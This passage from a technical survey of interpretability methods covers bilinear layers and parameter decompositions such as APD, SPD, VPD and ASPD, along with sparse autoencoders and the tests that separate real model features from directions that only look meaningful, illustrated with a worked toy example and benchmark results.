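This decomposition is exact for every input and requires no text data. Each term responds to one direction, and the sign of its eigenvalue determines whether it raises or lowers the output. Because each term squares the input's projection onto $v_k$, inputs along $v_k$ and $-v_k$ have the same effect, whereas inputs along a singular vector and its negative have opposite effects.

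If $W_1$ and $W_2$ both equal the example matrix, whose rows are $f_1=(1,0)$ and $f_2=(0.6,0.8)$, the eigenvectors depend on the choice of output.

| Output direction | First eigenvector (eigenvalue) | Second eigenvector (eigenvalue) |
|---|---|---|
| First neuron | $(1,\ 0)$ (1) | none |
| Second neuron | $(0.6,\ 0.8)$ (1) | none |
| Sum of the two | $(0.894,\ 0.447)$ (1.6) | $(0.447,\ -0.894)$ (0.4) |
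| First minus second | $(0.949,\ -0.316)$ (0.8) | $(0.316,\ 0.949)$ (−0.8) |

The individual neurons give the exact features, and their sum gives the same mixtures as SVD. Their difference gives one direction about 18 degrees from each feature. As with PRCA, the directions must be perpendicular only within the analysis of one output.

Pearce and colleagues found that a few eigenvectors accounted for much of the output in toy tasks, image classifiers and a small language model. They used the eigenvectors to spot overfitting in the image classifiers and to construct adversarial images. In the language model, they traced how a layer combines a negation with a word of positive or negative sentiment. This analysis depended on text because it used directions from SAEs.

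The main limitation is that the method requires a model trained with this layer, so it can't explain GPT-2 or Llama as they stand. Pearce and colleagues do report that bilinear layers perform competitively. The exact description also covers only one layer at a time, because two bilinear layers in sequence compute a polynomial of degree four, which no single interaction matrix can represent. It doesn't cover the softmax in attention either.

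### Components that may overlap

Parameter decomposition works on existing models. It writes each weight matrix as a sum

$$W=\sum_c u_cv_c^\top$$

in which the $v_c$ need not be perpendicular and there can be more terms than the rank. Infinitely many sums fit, so researchers train the components to meet four further conditions:

1. They add up to the original weights.
2. As few as possible are necessary on any one input.
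3. The others can be removed on that input, wholly or partly and in any combination, without changing the model's output.
4. Each component is simple.

The running example shows why these conditions favour the features. The layer applies $W$, adds a bias of $-0.7$ to each output and then applies a ReLU. Let $P_1$ contain only the first row of $W$ and $P_2$ only the second, so that $P_1$ reads $f_1$ and $P_2$ reads $f_2$.

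| Components kept | Output on an $f_1$ input | Output on an $f_2$ input |
|---|---|---|
| All | (0.3, 0) | (0, 0.3) |
| $P_1$ only | (0.3, 0) | (0, 0) |
| $P_2$ only | (0, 0) | (0, 0.3) |
| First singular term only | (0.1, 0.1) | (0.1, 0.1) |
| Second singular term only | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |

On an $f_1$ input, $P_2$ adds at most 0.6 to the second neuron, which switches on only above 0.7. Removing any fraction of $P_2$ therefore leaves the output unchanged. The same holds for $P_1$ on an $f_2$ input, so each input needs only one component. The two singular terms also add up to $W$ and are rank-one, but every input needs both, so they fail the second condition.

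Besides $P_1$ and $P_2$, another solution has one component that reads $(1,-0.75)$ and writes $(1,0.6)$, and one that reads $(0,1.25)$ and writes $(0.6,1)$. These also add up to $W$, and each gives zero on the other's feature, so each input again needs only one component. Each reading direction is 37 degrees from its feature. This solution no longer works if the layer also reads a third feature $f_3=(-0.6,0.8)$ with a third row and the same bias, because no direction in a plane is perpendicular to two of the features. Three components that read $f_1$, $f_2$ and $f_3$ still meet all four conditions, while the SVD still has two terms.

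### Judging importance with gradients

Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, introduced attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD). Most of them had worked on LIB. In APD each component is a full set of weights for the whole network, so a single component can represent a mechanism that spreads over several layers. Training minimizes three losses:

- Faithfulness is the mean squared difference between the sum of the components and the original weights.
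- Minimality compares the original outputs with those of a network built from only the most important components on each input. Gradients of the output with respect to the weights provide the estimate of importance.
- Simplicity penalizes the singular values of the active components, which pushes them towards low rank and few layers.

Braun and colleagues tested APD only on toy models whose mechanisms were known. In the small superposition network from *Toy Models of Superposition*, APD found one component for each input feature. It also separated the functions in a network that computes more nonlinear functions than it has neurons, and in a version that spreads them over several layers. The components matched the mechanisms with small errors.

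APD didn't scale beyond these toys. Every component takes as much memory as the whole model, and the results are sensitive to training settings.

Gradients also poorly predict the effect of removing a whole component. On an $f_1$ input, the gradient method gives the second singular term an importance of 0.2, which comes entirely from the term's effect on the first neuron. The second neuron is off, so its gradient is zero. But removing the term would raise that neuron's input from −0.1 to 0.1 and switch it on.

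### Random ablations

Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, replaced the gradient estimate with ablations. Their method, SPD, restricts each component to a rank-one piece of a single matrix. Each piece is called a subcomponent and takes only two vectors to store. A second network, the causal importance function, predicts a number $g$ between 0 and 1 for every subcomponent on every input. A value of 1 means the subcomponent is necessary on that input, and 0 means it can be removed.

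On each training step, SPD multiplies every subcomponent by a random number between its $g$ and 1. One loss penalizes the resulting change in the model's output, a second penalizes large values of $g$, and a third keeps the sum of the subcomponents close to the original weights.

The random numbers matter because fully removing every unimportant component can hide a false decomposition. Suppose that $f_1$ occurs in two kinds of text. A decomposition could contain a copy of $P_1$ for each kind, plus a third component equal to $-P_1$, so that the three sum to $P_1$. On each kind of text, only the matching copy would be marked as important. Removing the other two components gives the right output, but removing only the other copy leaves the matching copy and $-P_1$ to cancel, and $f_1$ vanishes. Random masks are often close enough to this second case to raise the loss, which should prevent feature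 splitting.

SPD recovered the mechanisms of toy models better than APD, was less sensitive to settings and did not shrink the learned weights as APD tends to. It was first tested on models only slightly larger than those used for APD, but other researchers later applied it to one layer of GPT-2 small.

SPD's main weakness is that its random masks test only typical combinations of subcomponents. A model may have thousands of supposedly unimportant subcomponents with small effects in both directions. Under random masks most of these effects cancel, but removing only the subcomponents that push one way can change the output a lot. No SPD study had tested for this when *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) presented the next version of the method.

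### Adversarial ablations in a small language model

The new method, VPD, comes from the interpretability company Goodfire. It keeps SPD's random masks and adds a second set, optimized by gradient ascent to damage the output as much as possible. Three further losses penalize the number of important subcomponents, how often each one is important, and the difference between the original weights and the sum of all subcomponents.

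The frequency penalty helps separate mechanisms that the rank-one rule allows to be merged. If one mechanism reads direction $a$ and another reads $b$, and both write $p$, their sum $p(a+b)^\top$ still has rank one. If $a$ and $b$ are perpendicular and never active together, either decomposition needs one component per input. VPD multiplies each component's importance on a token by $\log_2(1+n)$, where $n$ is its total importance in the batch. In a batch of 100 tokens, half with $a$ and half with $b$, the penalty is $100\log_2 101$, or about 666, for the merged component and about 567 in total for the separate ones.

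Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed a four-layer, 67-million-parameter transformer that they had trained on general text. They split its 24 attention and MLP matrices, but not its embeddings, into 38,912 subcomponents. About 10,000 of these stayed in use, and a typical token needed 205. Most of the query and key subcomponents they examined in the second attention layer had weight in every head. An SVD of one head's matrix can't find a mechanism shared between heads.

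The model's prediction loss was 2.71. With every subcomponent active and the leftover removed, it was 2.72, and with random masks it was 2.84. With only the important subcomponents kept, it was between 2.94 and 3.02, depending on the cut-off, which is about the loss the model had reached after a tenth of its training.

They then retrained VPD with between half and four times as many subcomponents. The number in use stayed between about 6,500 and 7,000 (by a slightly different count). For transcoders, sparse networks trained to replace an MLP, the number in use grew almost in proportion to the number available. This is good evidence that VPD doesn't split features merely because more subcomponents are available. VPD also reconstructed the model's predictions better than transcoders with the same number of active units, but that advantage disappeared when both methods were trained on the same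 objective.

In one experiment, a small set of components gave a misleading explanation of a model's prediction. On "The princess lost her crown", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586 after "lost". Keeping only six subcomponents raised it to 0.895, and their labels suggested a plausible explanation involving femaleness and verbs. But when the adversary chose which of the others to remove, the probability fell below 0.0005. A set of 150 subcomponents, selected with adversarial masks, kept it at 0.443. Ahmad and colleagues did not test their learned mask over singular directions adversarially, so their small circuits could be incomplete in the same way.

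VPD's robustness is limited. The table below shows how far the model's predictions move, in KL divergence, as the adversary takes more steps to choose its masks.

| Adversarial steps | KL divergence from the original model |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

Setting all the weight matrices to zero gives 67.2, so a strong adversary can do more than half that much damage by changing only subcomponents marked as unimportant. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete robustness isn't desirable, because an adversary can add up tiny interference from thousands of inactive mechanisms. That is reasonable, but they have no rule for how much robustness is enough. Without one, it is hard to tell whether a failure at 160 steps comes from harmless interference or a wrong decomposition.

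Some subcomponents also seemed to take part in two unrelated computations, one when the input pointed along the reading direction and the other when it pointed the opposite way. Singular vectors have the same problem with their two opposite directions.

As a practical test, they edited one subcomponent that responded to the start of emoticons to make the model predict a surprised face. The edit worked, but a LoRA adapter trained on 947 examples made the same change with fewer side effects. They had picked the task because the model seemed to have a few subcomponents devoted to emoticons.

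### Using activations to choose the components

Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (September 2026) argued in *Weights Read and Write Features* that the weights alone are compatible with too many decompositions and that activations can narrow the choice. Their method, ASPD, trains a weight decomposition together with an SAE on the residual stream. It pairs each SAE direction with one weight component, which is active only when that direction is. One loss trains the SAE to reconstruct the activations, and another trains the active components to reproduce the weight matrix's output. A fixed budget keeps about 32 components active per token.

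The second loss compares outputs at the matrix, whereas VPD compares the predictions of the whole model. VPD's training signal must therefore pass back through every later layer, which probably becomes harder as models get deeper. ASPD also drops two of VPD's requirements, that the components add up to the weights and that any combination of unimportant components can be removed.

Cao and colleagues decomposed one matrix in each of three models and tested whether the components were coherent. A language model was given four texts that activated a component and one that activated a different component, and had to pick the odd one out. Guessing gives an accuracy of 0.20. They ran the same test on a transcoder, whose encoder and decoder directions can serve as weight components.

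| Matrix | ASPD | Transcoder | VPD |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, MLP input | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.37 |
| Gemma-2-2B, MLP output | 0.62 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| Qwen-3-8B, attention output | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.22 |

Cao and colleagues ran VPD themselves and used one sparsity setting for all three models, so the comparison may understate how well a well-tuned VPD could do. Ignoring weakly important subcomponents, as VPD's developers recommend, raised its score on GPT-2 small to 0.53 but left it near chance on the other two. Adjusting the sparsity automatically didn't help. The transcoder's score on Qwen suggests that much of ASPD's advantage there comes from being trained on the matrix's own output, as transcoders are.

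Qwen-3-8B is the largest model in this line of work, but only one of its matrices was decomposed. The largest model Cao and colleagues decomposed as a whole is GPT-2 small, with 442,368 components over 72 matrices. On one indirect object identification (IOI) prompt, they found a query component and a key component in a known inhibition head, and removing the pair suppressed the head's attention to the repeated name. They found no component specific to "Mary" or "John" where the computation seemed to need one. Several components for "the token after a name" looked alike, which may be feature splitting.

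They also removed components from the weights to change chosen features of a separately trained SAE. In Qwen, only about 5% of the total change fell on the chosen features, though this was 6.7 times the share from removing random components.

Dropping the requirement that components add up to the weights could contribute to such side effects. In the running example, the component for $f_1$ is active only on $f_1$ inputs, where it has to write $(1,0.6)$. Any reading direction whose dot product with $f_1$ is 1 will do, including $f_1$ itself. But subtracting the component that reads $f_1$ from $W$ leaves

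$$\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&0.8\end{pmatrix},$$

which turns an $f_2$ input into $(0,0.64)$. That is too weak to pass the bias of $-0.7$, so deleting one feature's component also deletes the other feature. With the reading direction $(1,-0.75)$, the same edit would leave $f_2$ inputs unchanged. Training text in which both features sometimes occur together would select that direction, because the component would then have to ignore $f_2$.

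## Tests that separate features the model uses from directions that only look meaningful

Researchers support their claims about a candidate feature with four kinds of evidence. A direction may be:

- readable, if a person or a language model can describe the inputs that activate it, and the description predicts how it responds to new inputs;
- stable, if the method returns it again with a different random seed, sample of text or number of directions;
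- part of a complete account, if the whole set of directions reproduces the model's behaviour, including on inputs unlike those in the sample;
- causal, if changing it changes the output in the way that the researcher predicted.

Any of these can hold without the others. In the running example, "fire" is $(1,0)$ and "ice" is $(0.6,0.8)$. The layer with bias $-0.7$ gives scores of $(0.3,0)$ on a fire input and $(0,0.3)$ on an ice input. We also keep the third coordinate from the LIB example, which no later computation uses.

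| Candidate | Readable | Stable | Complete | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The semi-NMF part $(-0.4, 0.8)$ | yes | no | no | no |
| The third coordinate | no | yes | no | no |
| 1,000 random directions in the plane | no | no | yes | no |
| One random direction, $(0.894, 0.447)$ | no | no | no | yes |

The semi-NMF part fits the label "ice" on every input, but removing it turns an ice input into a fire one. Running semi-NMF from another starting point can also give a different part. On any large sample, PCA returns the third coordinate as its first component, although that coordinate's sign is unrelated to the text and removing it changes nothing.

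The thousand random directions can together represent any point in the plane, so they reproduce the layer's output on every input. If we spread the activation evenly over them, each supplies at most about 0.002 of it, and removing one has no visible effect. The single random direction has the same amount, 0.894, in both kinds of input, so nobody could label it. Yet we can calculate exactly what adding it does from the weights. On a fire input, it changes the scores from $(0.3,0)$ to $(1.19,0.79)$.

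### Readable directions in models that have learned nothing

A model with random weights is the right control for readability. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on the residual streams of Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on randomized versions of the same models. In one version they replaced every weight matrix with random numbers of the same mean and variance, and in another they kept the trained token embeddings and randomized the rest. They also ran the trained model with fresh noise in place of each token's embedding, so that no token had the same vector twice.

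A language model described 100 directions from each SAE, then used each description to judge whether the activating tokens were marked correctly in a set of examples. On the largest model, the scores for the trained and randomized versions overlapped, while the noise version scored near chance. The SAEs also reconstructed the activations about equally well. On the smallest models, the randomized versions scored noticeably worse.

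A random network can give readable directions because the text itself has structure. The same token always starts from the same vector, and random layers seem to preserve enough of that vector for an SAE to find a direction for the token. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each direction's activation spread over different tokens. In the trained models the spread grew with depth, while in the randomized ones most directions kept responding to one or a few tokens. Training therefore changed the directions in a way that the readability score did not measure.

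Millidge and Black compared their word lists with those from an SVD of random matrices. This control is easier to pass than a random network run on text, because it uses no text that could supply a pattern. Semi-NMF needs the random-network control, because Shafran and colleagues used sentences about chosen concepts, and a random network might also give readable parts for those sentences.

Another control keeps the trained model and randomizes the SAE. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs with 73,728 directions on a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, along with three restricted versions:

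- a frozen decoder, whose directions stay at their random starting values;
- a soft-frozen decoder, whose directions must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with their starting values;
- a frozen encoder, which fixes at random what each direction responds to, apart from a threshold.

On a readability test much like that of Heap and colleagues, the fully trained SAE scored 0.90 and the soft-frozen SAE scored 0.88. The frozen encoder did much worse, with about 30% of its directions scoring above 0.7.

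### What stability is worth

PCA is a useful baseline for stability because it is stable almost by construction. It has an exact solution, so it needs no random seed, and its first ten directions are the same whether one computes ten or a hundred. If another method is as stable as PCA, the data and the method's assumptions determine its answer, but those assumptions may still be wrong. The SVD of a weight matrix is stable for the same reasons as PCA. A harder test for the SVD is to change the matrix slightly, for example by using a later training checkpoint, because directions with nearly equal singular values can then rotate a lot.

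SAEs and semi-NMF depend on a random start. Barez and colleagues note that often fewer than half of an SAE's directions reappear with a new seed. Chance can't explain the ones that do, because the best match for a given direction among 73,728 random ones in Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 dimensions has a cosine of only about 0.1. However, Korznikov and colleagues observed that SAE directions tend to stay near their random starting values, so two runs with the same seed could return similar directions from different text. Researchers should therefore change the seed as well as the sample.

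Stability can also help to select components. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a team that estimated how much each connection in a model contributes to a task, then dropped the connections that helped on some samples of the data and hurt on others. The team's circuits matched the full models especially closely on most tasks. The stability filter may not be the only reason, because the team also changed how it chose among the remaining connections.

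### Simplified models that fail on new inputs

A test of completeness needs data from a different distribution. Suppose that 99% of the text in the running example is about fire and 1% is about ice. The best single direction is then almost $(1,0)$, and it keeps 99.4% of the mean square activation. After projection onto this direction, the model still ranks the right token first for every fire input. But an ice input becomes about $(0.6,0)$, which is too weak to activate either neuron, so the output is $(0,0)$. The simplified model is therefore right 99% of the time on this text, but it would be wrong on every input from a text about ice.

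In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) found the same problem in trained transformers. They trained a two-layer model on sequences of nested brackets, with 20 types of bracket and at most ten levels of nesting. To close a bracket correctly, the model has to find the most recent one that is still open, and its second attention layer does this. They computed the SVD of that layer's keys and queries on 1,000 training sequences, then ran the model with the keys and queries projected onto the leading singular vectors.

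The simplified model with four dimensions made nearly the same predictions as the original on bracket patterns from the training data. On new patterns, the original was still almost perfect, but the simplified model often disagreed with it. On sequences with more than ten levels, the original got about 75% right, and a simplified model with eight dimensions failed at levels 11 and 12 in cases where the original succeeded. The leading directions seem to capture coarse facts, such as whether the nesting level is odd or even, while the original also relies on finer ones.

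Friedman and colleagues also tested a simplification that erred in the opposite direction, replacing the attention pattern with one that puts all its weight on the highest-scoring position. The simplified model closely matched the original except on deeper nesting, where it did slightly better. Someone who studied only the simplified model would have overestimated how well the original handles deeper nesting.

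They repeated the SVD test on four-layer models that predict the next character of Java code, simplifying one attention head at a time. The simplified models agreed with the originals more often on Java than on JavaScript, PHP and Go. The gap was largest for closing brackets and for names that had appeared earlier. When they simplified one head that seems to copy earlier text, agreement on repeated names fell to 75% in Java and as low as 61% in the other languages. Deeper nesting in Java produced no clear gap, perhaps because real code gives other clues about which bracket comes next. These are small models, and simplifying several heads at once could make the gaps larger.

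A feature can also have low variance even when it is common in the sample. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) found that a small network with only its top two principal components still identified an easy feature perfectly, but its accuracy on a harder feature stayed at chance until it had at least four. More varied text wouldn't necessarily fix this. LIB's Jacobian step protects against low variance, but LIB still drops directions that had almost no effect on its own sample.

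### Why good reconstruction does not identify the features

Reconstruction is the easiest part of completeness to measure. To test whether good reconstruction means that an SAE has found the right features, Korznikov and colleagues used artificial activations with known features. They drew 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions and made each activation a sum of about 20 of them. They trained four kinds of SAE on these activations, with the correct number of directions and the correct sparsity.

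When all features were equally common, three of the four sparse autoencoders (SAEs) explained about 67% of the variance but found almost none of the features. One of these SAEs matched only 3 of the 3,200 features with a cosine similarity above 0.8. The fourth SAE, which keeps a fixed number of directions active on each input, found 99.9% of the features. Korznikov and colleagues attribute this result to its stricter sparsity rule.

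PCA with 20 directions would explain only about a quarter of the variance in such data. Most of the SAEs' 67% therefore comes from choosing a different 20 of 3,200 directions for each input, which can produce a good fit even when the directions are wrong.

They also made some features far more common than others, as in real text. All four SAEs then explained 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the features and the fourth recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered features were common ones. With these frequencies, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all activity, so an SAE can do well on reconstruction while missing most of the features.

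The true features of Gemma-2-2B are unknown, but the results from restricted SAEs are a similar reason for caution. One type of SAE explained 85% of the variance when fully trained, 79% with a soft-frozen decoder and 58% with a frozen one. A high score therefore shows that the directions are close enough to approximate the activations together, much of which a fairly random dictionary can also do.

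Decompositions that fit a sample equally well make different predictions only when researchers remove a direction or give the model a combination that the sample didn't contain.

### Causal tests across several methods

Adding any large enough vector to a model's activations changes its output, so steering and ablation experiments need random directions of the same length as a control. Random directions are a weak control, because in 2,304 dimensions they typically have a cosine of only about 0.02 with any particular direction that a later layer reads. Random mixtures of the candidate directions are a stronger control, because they stay in the part of the space that the model probably uses. A good test should also check that the intervention doesn't change unrelated behavior.

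*RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark that tests whether a method can find a direction, or a group of directions, for one attribute of an entity, such as the continent of a city. The researchers run the model on a prompt about Paris and replace the component of its activations along those directions with the component from a prompt about Tokyo. The model should then output Asia as the continent of Paris but still output French as its language. The score averages how often the target attribute changes as intended and how often the other attributes stay the same.

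*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) applies the same kind of swap to more tasks, including multiple-choice questions and two-digit addition. For addition, the target is whether the model carries a one. The main supervised method in both benchmarks is distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a subspace directly on examples of successful swaps. The single coordinates in the table come from a learned mask, which also uses such examples.

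| Directions | RAVEL, new entities | RAVEL, new contexts | MIB, continent of a city | MIB, position of the right answer | MIB, carrying a one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole vector | 40.5% | 39.5% | 48% | 44% | 35% |
| PCA | 39.5% | 39.1% | 63% | 52% | 37% |
| SAE | 48.6% | 46.8% | 64% | 51% | 38% |
| Single coordinates | 52.2% | 49.8% | 66% | 63% | 47% |
| DAS | 56.5% | 57.3% | 75% | 77% | 54% |

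The RAVEL figures are for Llama-2 7B at its best layer. The MIB figures are averages over layers. They are for Llama 3.1 8B on addition and Gemma-2-2B on the other two tasks. A version of DAS also trained to leave other attributes unchanged reached 60.1% and 65.6% on RAVEL.

An edit that does nothing should score about 50% on RAVEL, because it never changes the target attribute but always preserves the others. PCA and the SAE both score below that. Huang and colleagues picked their directions with a classifier that predicts the attribute, but a direction can predict an attribute well without being the one the model uses. Mueller and colleagues learned a mask from the swaps themselves for PCA directions, SAE directions and coordinates, so their comparison of the directions is fairer.

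Neither PCA nor SAE directions improved on single coordinates overall, and Mueller and colleagues conclude that coordinates can be useful units of analysis. But most of these tests used the residual stream, where coordinates have no special status in principle, so the mask over coordinates is close to a control with arbitrary axes. On this reading, the unsupervised directions did no better than arbitrary ones with supervised selection. The differences among the three methods also shrink at the best layer. For a city's continent in Gemma, the SAE scored 72%, coordinates 71% and PCA 70%, against 85% for DAS.

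Low scores can have other causes. On the multiple-choice task, PCA had only about 100 examples. On addition, even DAS did poorly, and Mueller and colleagues suggest that the models may not represent carrying as a separate variable.

Measuring each part's effect accurately doesn't guarantee finding the right mechanism. Mueller and colleagues trained a model with a known circuit and checked how well different methods ranked its connections. The exact method, which replaces each connection's activations one at a time, had an AUROC of 0.28, below the 0.44 of random scores, while the best gradient-based estimate reached 0.81. They suggest that the exact method did poorly because its long running time limited the number of examples, and because the effects of changing connections separately needn't predict the effect of changing several together.

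The restricted SAEs of Korznikov and colleagues also did well on RAVEL in tests on Gemma-2-2B, where a trained mask selected the SAE directions to swap. The fully trained SAE scored 0.72–0.74 at most sparsity settings, the soft-frozen one scored up to 0.78, and the one with a frozen decoder scored only 0.57–0.62. The soft-frozen directions aren't really random, because a cosine limit of 0.8 lets each one turn by up to 37 degrees. Even a direction that starts perpendicular to a feature can reach a cosine of 0.6 with it. Training the directions therefore does help, but these edits seem to need only rough alignment with the features.

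*AxBench* (2025) found that simple baselines steer models better than SAEs do. *Steering LLMs?* argues that this result understates how well SAEs can steer. With a supervised procedure for selecting and labelling directions, SAEs performed nearly as well as the benchmark's LoRA reference. The choice of directions therefore explains much of the earlier gap, and it may also explain much of the gap in the semi-NMF comparison.

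The RAVEL and MIB comparisons do not include singular vectors of weight matrices, semi-NMF or LIB. The evidence for these methods comes from their developers' own comparisons, such as LIB against PCA. Arad and colleagues report that the only team to enter MIB's variable track in the 2025 shared task improved the scores with low-dimensional and non-linear projections.

Entering these methods in MIB looks feasible, because it accepts any method that rewrites an activation vector in new coordinates and can convert it back. LIB can do this if one keeps the directions it drops as a remainder, and SVD can if one extends the singular vectors to a full basis. Semi-NMF has no exact inverse, but neither do SAEs, and adding back the reconstruction error would solve that. Semi-NMF would also need tests on MLP neurons, where Shafran and colleagues applied it.

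Weight SVD gives a supervised mask a very large pool of directions to choose from, because a model has hundreds or thousands of matrices. The control should therefore use the same masking method to select from an equally large pool of random directions.
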